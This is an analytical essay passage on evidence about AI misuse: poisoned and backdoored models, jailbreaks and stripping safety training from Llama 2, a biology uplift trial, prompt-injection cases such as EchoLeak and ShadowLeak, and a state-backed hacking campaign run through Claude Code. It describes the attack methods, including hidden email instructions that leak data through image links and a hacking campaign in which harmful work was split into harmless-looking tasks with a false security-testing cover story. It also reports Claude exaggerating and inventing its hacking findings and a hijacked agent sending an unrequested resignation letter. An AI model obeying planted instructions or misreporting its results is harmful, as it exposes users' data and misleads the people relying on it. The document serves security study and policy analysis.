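All three studies were laboratory experiments, so they can't satisfy a sceptic who wants evidence of a real victim. Carlini and colleagues did look for real attacks, by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match in the first dataset was a domain that a speculator had bought to show advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in the second. Their search covered one method of attack and ended before the 2023 paper appeared.

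People do tamper with training data, as the workers who sabotaged their employer's labels did. Lorica and Loukides also count websites that manipulate their search rankings as poisoners. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* warns that models may absorb the false stories that troll farms publish in bulk. But troll farms usually aim those stories at human readers, so any effect on a model may be accidental.

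The lack of known victims is better evidence against backdoors that criminals have already used than against backdoors that have not yet been triggered. Once triggered, an agent that downloads and runs a stranger's program may leave traces that an investigator can find. Before that, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

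## Jailbreaks and the claim that the information is already online

Poisoning a model takes planning and some luck, but any user can try to jailbreak a chatbot. Users began trying soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people denied that jailbreaks worked, but many researchers and executives doubted that they did much harm, because the answers embarrassed the company but gave users little information they couldn't find with a search engine.

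### "Just like a web search engine"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses on AI, made this argument in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter he wrote after taking part in a US Senate forum. He was sure that AI would save time for someone trying to build a bioweapon, but thought a search engine or word processor would too. An attack takes many steps, from planning and experiments to manufacture and release, and he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge effect on the whole process.

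Ng relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tool helps with a fraction f of the work and makes that part instant, the whole job goes faster by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If f is 10%, the factor is about 1.11, and at least 90% of the effort remains. The rule suits someone who can do every step and wants to save time. But a beginner may be unable to do one of the steps at all, and that step stops the project even if an expert could do it quickly. A tool that gets the beginner past it is worth far more than a 10% saving. Ng suspected that if AI did turn out to help dramatically, it would be by revealing specialized procedures that weren't publicly known.

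Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that some steps in making bioweapons required "knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that existing AI tools could already fill in some of these steps (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*). He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

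In December 2023, the academics Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar gave a different reason for not worrying about jailbreaks. They argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that safety training had mostly achieved its real purpose, which was to stop chatbots from insulting or misleading users who had not asked for that. They called it "silly" to blame the developer when a user tricks a chatbot into an insult. They also did not expect safety training to stop serious criminals. A government can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from a model that is free to download.

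They compared jailbreaks to the posts that slip past a social network's moderators. A single failure usually does little damage, and the company can read its logs afterwards and block the offenders. They made an exception for assistants with access to a person's email or files, because hidden instructions in a message could lead to theft. They expected the comparison to fit less well as AI systems gained more autonomy.

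In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They still thought it useful to test models and train them to refuse. They considered refusal important for content that is harmful in itself, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

Ng argues that the information is available elsewhere, while Narayanan and colleagues argue that unrestricted models are available. The second argument depends on how capable those models are. A criminal who can download a model as capable as the leading chatbot gains nothing by jailbreaking the chatbot, but if the chatbot is much more capable, a jailbreak may be his only way to get that level of help.

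### Measuring marginal risk

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers and that quickly leaked. According to the letter, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. The comparison shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards than ChatGPT, but not how much a con artist would gain from using it, since he can write such a note himself.

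Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what a study would need to show. They wrote about open models, whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, but the same steps work for a jailbroken chatbot. One of their own examples is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

1. The threat: who would misuse the model, and how? The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, and they target public figures and people they know.
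2. Existing risk: how common was the harm before? People had long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 users of one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 such images of women with older software.
3. Existing defences: what already limits the harm? Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removals.
4. Evidence of added risk: what can people do now that they couldn't do before? They can adjust an open model to depict a particular person, and once they share that version, others can use it without any skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real cases with clear harm.
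5. Ease of defence: can society adapt? Nobody can recall models that run on a laptop or phone, but the authorities and online platforms can act against versions made for this purpose and against the pictures themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what could change the answer? Offenders may move to small or encrypted platforms, for example, where takedowns don't reach them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerably to this risk, even though Photoshop is decades old. "People could already do that" is therefore a poor answer when a new tool lets many more people do it. Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find software flaws. They knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded, and attackers and defenders already had automated tools. But they assumed that defenders would still have better tools than attackers,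 and that more capable models wouldn't change the balance dramatically.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their list and found six incomplete. The study on bioweapons didn't compare the model's answers with what was already on the internet or consider existing controls on raw materials and on machines that make DNA. They claimed only that these studies weren't enough to show an added risk, not that they were wrong. Some of the co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organizations that release or host open models, but the standard is reasonable regardless of their affiliations.

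A lot depends on the baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues leave the analyst to choose. Suppose that each new model makes a harmful task 20% easier than the last one did. Compared with its predecessor, no single release looks alarming. After five releases, however, the task is easier by a factor of

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.5$$

A developer who compares each new model with those already on the market could approve all five without ever reporting a large marginal risk.

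### Models that anyone can download

Kapoor and colleagues also set out the case for open models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records elsewhere. Scientists can look inside it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Open models also let more people decide what a model may say, rather than just a few companies. Zuckerberg made a commercial argument at a Senate forum in September 2023, telling reporters that open source "helps level the playing field", according to Fortune (2023). Meta had released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, free of charge that July.

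People who attended the forum said that Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, challenged Zuckerberg there. Harris said his engineers, after some prompting, had got Llama 2 to explain in detail how to make weaponized anthrax. This demonstration doesn't show whether the instructions were correct, or better than what a web search would find.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the release before the Senate Intelligence Committee the following week. He said open language models had been around for three years and "the harm had not materialized so far", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also said Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, spent thousands of hours on red-team testing, and offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, doubted that such testing would have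 revealed the harms Facebook later caused.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research organization Palisade, told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that a group he led had removed the safety training from a mid-sized Llama 2 that summer for a couple of hundred dollars. Removing it from the largest version cost no more. The altered models still followed instructions but no longer refused harmful ones. Meta's safety training therefore worked only if users left it in place. Anyone who stole the weights of a closed model could remove its safety training too.

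Ladish said the altered model would answer any question but was "just not that smart", so it wasn't much help for many purposes, and he didn't claim it was dangerous. He agreed with Kapoor and colleagues that researchers should measure what a model adds beyond a search engine. If Google takes five seconds to find something and the model takes two, the difference doesn't matter. But he thought bioterrorism might be different. Few people have both the ability and the wish to commit it, so a model that made ten times as many people capable of it could matter a great deal.

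Ladish's result strengthens the sceptics' case against worrying about jailbreaks, because a criminal who can remove the safeguards from an open model doesn't need to jailbreak a guarded one. But it also means that if an open model turns out to be more useful to criminals than anyone expected, its developer can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Novices in a laboratory

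*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what a chatbot adds to a search engine by giving some people both and others only the search engine. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they practised the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus that isn't known to cause disease.

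The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests and answers, were off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no other instruction and no guidance on which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

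The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Having AI didn't significantly change the share who completed all three tasks. AI may have helped people grow cells. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among regular attenders. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one difference may look significant by chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group had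 succeeded.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the main comparison to show much, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI, though the number could plausibly be from seven to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the one they had planned.

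The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The internet group's results also complicate the claim that the information is already online. Participants had search engines, textbooks and scientific papers, but 71 of the 76 still failed. Information alone evidently isn't enough for most novices, so a chatbot that merely repeats it adds little, as the sceptics say. But a model that supplied the missing skill, for example by spotting what had gone wrong in an experiment, could add a lot even if every fact it used was public. The models of 2025 often failed to do this. They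 frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Some of the difficulty may have come from the users. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that novices may get better at using AI, and that the study's results don't describe the worst case. The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

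The trial took place about two years after Amodei's testimony, at the start of the period he had named. AI was not yet filling in all the missing pieces for novices. However, the trial included no trained biologists, and he might have had them in mind too.

### Safeguards added before the proof

Anthropic had already acted without waiting for such evidence. In 2025 it gave its model Claude Opus 4 a stricter set of protections, known as ASL-3, although it was unsure whether the model was dangerous enough to require them, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. Opus 4 was one of the models Hong and colleagues gave their participants that summer.

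The trial doesn't show that the decision was a mistake. A developer has to choose its safeguards before release, without knowing what the model will do when other people use it. Even the trial didn't rule out a benefit of up to 2.6 times. If a mistake could contribute to many deaths, a company can reasonably act on a risk it considers unlikely.

Anthropic was more worried by June 2026, when it released two versions of a new model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version and had added safeguards. In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explained in September that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

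Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to make chemical or biological weapons.

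This is consistent with the trial, since the models were about a year apart and the people were different. A novice who can't keep cells alive needs practice at the bench, which a chatbot can't easily provide. A well-funded team already has a laboratory and people who know how to use it, but it may lack one kind of specialist. A model that could answer like that specialist would help the team far more than the novice. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a page on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, summarizes a tabletop exercise from the system card in which generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. Tabletop exercises test planning and knowledge but not laboratory work.

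The standards of proof also differed. Hong and colleagues looked for a measurable difference between two groups, whereas Anthropic gave its own assessment of how its model might help a dangerous minority. Anthropic also benefits commercially from seeming to have a powerful model and to handle it responsibly, so its assessment deserves outside checking.

The safeguards make the model less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic had come to consider its earlier protections against bioweapons insufficient, and HLTH (2026), a health-industry organization, reported that Fable 5 would pass many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad". If the sceptics are right, students and medical researchers are getting worse answers for very little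 gain in safety.

### Missing evidence about newer models

Whether a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. LeCun could point to three years of open models without serious harm, but those models were much weaker than 2026 models. By early October 2026, nobody had published a randomized laboratory trial with a model from that year, so the best experiment available used models that have since been surpassed.

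Repeating it with newer models would be expensive. Suppose that 6.6% of novices again succeed with the internet alone (p₁), and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2% (p₂) at the usual level of significance. The standard formula for the number of people in each group gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 320$$

That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce the number, because more people would succeed.

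Even a larger trial of novices wouldn't test how much AI helps well-resourced groups, which was Anthropic's worry in June. The evidence on that question comes mainly from small numbers of experts. In September 2026 Anthropic again judged that its latest model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, and again expressed some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the tests behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. A trial with trained biologists, some using the newest closed models and others using the best open models with their safety training removed, would show how much jailbreaking the closed models adds to the help open models already give.

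## Prompt injection and the vendors' replies

Even some researchers who expected little harm from jailbreaks took prompt injection seriously, because its victim is usually the user. Companies that sell AI assistants have fixed many of the weaknesses researchers reported to them, but OpenAI has admitted that it may never remove their cause.

### A fix that works for databases

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and compared it to SQL injection, an old weakness of websites that use databases.

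SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and a careless programmer has it insert whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks in a fixed command. The surname O'Brien causes an error because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark followed by his own command, such as one that deletes the customer records.

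The dependable fix is a parameterized query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the surname separately. The database compares the surname with those it has stored but never runs it as a command, whatever it contains.

Willison hoped that companies like OpenAI would offer separate inputs for instructions and for the text to work on. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs and that prompt injection still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison thought this fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

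The reason is that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid s,\, u,\, d)$$

A model's input combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the email or web page that the model is working on. A developer can put markers around the email or page, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions inside the markers. But the marked text still has to influence the output, or the model couldn't summarize it, and no part of the calculation treats that text purely as data. So the model only tends to ignore instructions in the wrong place, whereas a database follows a strict rule.

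Users often want the assistant to follow instructions in an email. If a user asks it to deal with the morning's mail, it should carry out a colleague's request for the meeting agenda but not a stranger's request for a bank statement, even though both are polite and written in plain English.

Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a filter that works 99% of the time wouldn't satisfy him. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones. That helps against people who repeat the same message, but less against someone who learns from each failure. Willison added that anyone who can write a sentence is a potential attacker, and that developers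 must retest whenever the model changes.

People were already trying prompt injection. On September 15, 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. Users soon got it to threaten the president and accuse a senator of being a serial killer. The company was embarrassed, but the bot had no access to anything worth stealing.

### Instructions on a web page

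The pranksters addressed the bot directly, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could influence someone else's chatbot without contacting it, by leaving instructions where the model would read them. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, for instance, Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing. Instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when they were invisible to the user.

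Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built with GPT-4. They described how attackers might steal private data, recommend fraudulent websites, falsify summaries or make an assistant unusable. They also expected that an injected email could spread like a computer worm if it made an assistant send copies to the user's contacts. Their evidence was a set of examples, which showed that the attacks were possible but not how reliably they would work.

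They also pointed out that these attacks need less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. This weakens the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, because these attacks don't require them. But the attacker still needs a model with access to something valuable, and in early 2023 most people used chatbots that could only reply with text.

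### Closing the way out

Once companies connected assistants to mailboxes and files, researchers began reporting ways to steal the data in them. An attacker needs three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant must have access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Customers buy an email assistant for the first two, so vendors have mostly tried to block the third.

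*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case of prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. In February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this in July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying clickable links.

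In June 2025, researchers reported a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. A flaw in the email program Superhuman could send the contents of dozens of messages, including medical and legal ones, to an attacker's Google Form. Willison praised the company for treating the report as a high priority and fixing the cause, a setting that let the program load images from a Google address.

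These companies took the reports seriously, and some fixed the flaws within a few months. But each fix blocked only one route for data to leave and left the model as easy to mislead as before. This approach works poorly for web-browsing agents, since data could leave through any site the agent can visit. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* gives the example of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity said it had patched a reported injection, but the problem remained, and the same thing happened after the next report. Schulhoff thinks Perplexity can't fix the problem without removing much of what the browser does.

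### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a firm's data by sending one email to an employee, who didn't have to click anything or even open the message. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's computer then sent those details out when it tried to load the image.

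*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Security got a prompt injection past three defenses Microsoft already had in place for Copilot: a classifier to detect such injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which Copilot could load images. Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can, so the attack exposed the employee's emails, files and messages.

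The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. The company began repairs by April and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On June 11, Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database, which makes its own assessments, rated it 7.5, or high. Both ratings reflect that the attacker needed no account and the victim didn't have to do anything. Such scores describe how much damage a flaw could do, not how likely anyone is to use it.

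SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had exploited the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral agree that private reporting of the flaw prevented harm. Although the data was taken only in a researchers' test, they call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system".

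Even with that qualification, the claim to be first is doubtful. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast (*Sander Schulhoff 2.0*), Schulhoff recalled MathGPT, a website that solved mathematics problems by having GPT-3 write code and then running it. Someone got GPT-3 to write code that revealed the site's secret OpenAI key, then reported the problem to the owner. On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) called it an extended version of an attack already seen "in a dozen different products".

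Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know whether anyone exploited the flaw, although it also has a reason to hope that nobody did. Its customers would have had trouble finding out, because an employee would have seen a broken image at most. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers and network might have seen nothing. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that nobody exploited these flaws than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find their files locked.

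### From "a whole new paradigm" to "unlikely"

OpenAI's public position on prompt injection has changed less than its products have. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that stopping prompt injections every time would take "a whole new paradigm" and that language models might never suit certain purposes, but that OpenAI was working on new approaches (Willison, 2023).

Altman was apparently more hopeful at a security conference OpenAI held in 2025. Someone in the audience asked how people should use agents that could do real harm, given that even a defence that worked 99.999% of the time wouldn't stop attackers. One attendee recalled him answering that people should not deploy such agents, and that some of OpenAI's research might solve the problem completely. The attendee wrote this down from memory more than two days later and told readers to treat it with caution.

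In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. If the attendee remembered correctly, Altman had advised against using a similar kind of agent. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the company had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added several layers of protection, but that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025).

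Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed the admission and liked the option of letting the agent browse without access to the user's accounts. He was less impressed by a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When he tried it on an online banking site and on GitHub, where programmers store code, the agent carried on.

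Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". By then OpenAI had trained a language model to attack its own agent. This attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, several times if needed, before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before criminals do.

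The attacking model found methods that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In one test, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. The company published no figures for how often the attacks worked before or after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became.

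The comparison with scams is partly fair. Banks have never eliminated fraud, and they stay in business by limiting transfers and watching for unusual payments. OpenAI can also monitor for new attacks across all its users and update every copy of the agent at once. But the copies share weaknesses, so a message that works on one may work on thousands, while a con artist has to deceive each victim separately.

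OpenAI also asks users to protect themselves by limiting which accounts the agent can reach, checking its actions before confirming them, and giving it narrow tasks. Willison considers it unfair to leave such decisions to users. Many practitioners in the earlier surveys had assumed that a model's supplier would handle attacks on it, but OpenAI was telling customers that it couldn't fully do so.

### The confusable deputy

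ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency that advises on computer security, likened prompt injection to SQL injection in an early warning. But in December 2025, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because it leads security staff to expect a complete fix.

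David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special permissions on his behalf. David C argues that a language model, unlike an ordinary program, can't be corrected so that the trick stops working, so its developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes control it and should limit what it can do. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. For example, an assistant shouldn't be able to search the company's files while it is reading a stranger's email.

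Ordinary software can enforce this rule, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the rule makes the assistant less useful, since people want it to read a customer's complaint and look up the order in the same step. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, David C suggests it may have to do the job without a language model. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. Schulhoff reports that he and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke every defence they tested once attackers could adapt to it.

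David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Programmers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer methods became standard only after about a decade of break-ins.

### Is it too early for large attacks?

Sceptics can reasonably ask why there have been no disasters if language models are so easy to mislead. In December 2025, the host of Lenny's Podcast read out an answer from Alex Komoroske, who heads the software company Common Tools. Komoroske said the only reason there had been no massive attack was "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured". Schulhoff, who ran the prompt-injection contest HackAPrompt and sells courses on AI security, agreed and said that nothing very damaging had happened yet. In his own article, he says this is because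 companies hadn't deployed agents widely and the agents weren't very good yet.

Copilot is a difficult case for Komoroske's version. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, when the first of its two flaws was still unpatched. It had access to private data, read emails from strangers, and had a way to send data out. If low adoption were the only obstacle, criminals should already have found those businesses worth attacking.

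Schulhoff's second reason fits the case better. Copilot could leak information but couldn't send an email or make a payment by itself, and a thief usually has to do more work to turn stolen documents into money. Other explanations also fit. A criminal who wants to read a company's mail can send an employee a fake login page, which is easier than getting past three of Microsoft's defences. Researchers may have found the flaws first, or some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

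The argument that serious attacks are rare because few people use agents is also hard to disprove. Its supporters can attribute a quiet year to low adoption and treat any large attack as confirmation. A fair test would need an agent that many people use, that can do something profitable for a criminal, and whose vendor publishes the number of failed and successful attacks. If such an agent went several years without serious losses, Komoroske would have to give up his explanation.

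Schulhoff himself estimates that prompt injection and jailbreaks are no concern in 99% of cases. A customer-service chatbot with no access to databases or tools can say something embarrassing, but a user could get the same words from ChatGPT. A chatbot that retrieves documents is safe if it can see only those the user is allowed to see, and an agent that writes code is safe in a sealed environment without outside data. He worries most about assistants that can both read email from strangers and send messages. His 99% is a rough guess, and companies have been adding these abilities to their products.

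### Six thousand emails

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test of such an assistant in February 2026. Irarrázaval, a programmer, gave an email address to an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He stored a secret in a file and invited readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to make the agent reveal it. His instructions to the agent were about 15 lines long and told it never to disclose the file or run commands in response to an email.

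Within three days, 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails. Some pretended to be support staff or auditors, and others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. None of them got the secret. By June, 2,000 people had made about 6,000 failed attempts (Willison, 2026). Willison found this surprising and took it as a sign that the leading companies' training was making injections much harder.

If each email had been an independent attempt with the same chance p of success, 6,000 failures would limit how large p could be. The highest value that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is given by

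$$(1-p)^{6000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.0005$$

or one in 2,000. An attacker who reached a million assistants at that rate would succeed 500 times. The true rate might be far lower, but the test can't show that.

The test was also easier for the agent than ordinary use would be. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its notes that the volume suggested an organized security exercise. In ordinary use, an assistant might see one malicious message among hundreds of harmless ones and have much less reason to be suspicious. The instructions also named the file that the attackers wanted, and the agent never had a good reason to reveal it. Schulhoff argues that it is easier to teach a model never to do something than to teach it to do something, such as sending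 an email, only on the right occasions.

Irarrázaval credits his result to a capable model and clear instructions. Schulhoff considers such instructions the worst kind of defence, because they failed completely in his 2023 contest. Irarrázaval didn't run the same agent without them, so we can't tell how much they helped. The models had changed a great deal in three years, and Irarrázaval suspects that a weaker one would have failed.

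Most people sent only one-off messages, an average of three each. Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. A larger competition, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, supports his view (Dziemian 2026). In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts, an average of about 590 each, to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against all 13 of the models they attacked. One success is a low bar with so many attempts, but it may be enough for a criminal.

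Willison still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage. A company can tolerate one bad draft in 2,000 if an employee reads each draft before it goes out, but accepting the same rate from an agent that pays invoices by itself would be reckless.

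## AI agents that break into computer systems

Besides hijacking someone else's assistant, attackers can use their own agents to break into computers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled that in March 2025 criminals were still copying and pasting from chatbots to write malware and phishing emails. By September, he said, one group had automated most of a spying operation. Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account or thought the company was exaggerating the operation's importance.

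### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 13, 2025) that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into "a small number" of them. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

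The hackers chose the targets and wrote a program to run the campaign. The program divided each break-in into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The hackers also told Claude it was helping a security firm test its client's defences. Claude then surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People had to approve the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

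Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one of the full report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic also admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have passwords, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery.

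### What the critics wanted to see

The most common complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check the story or use it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files. Reports on break-ins usually include them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that other organizations use these to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detected the techniques it described.

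Within a day of the announcement, a columnist for SC Media took the claim seriously but noted that such claims usually come with coordination with government agencies, statements from the victims, and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

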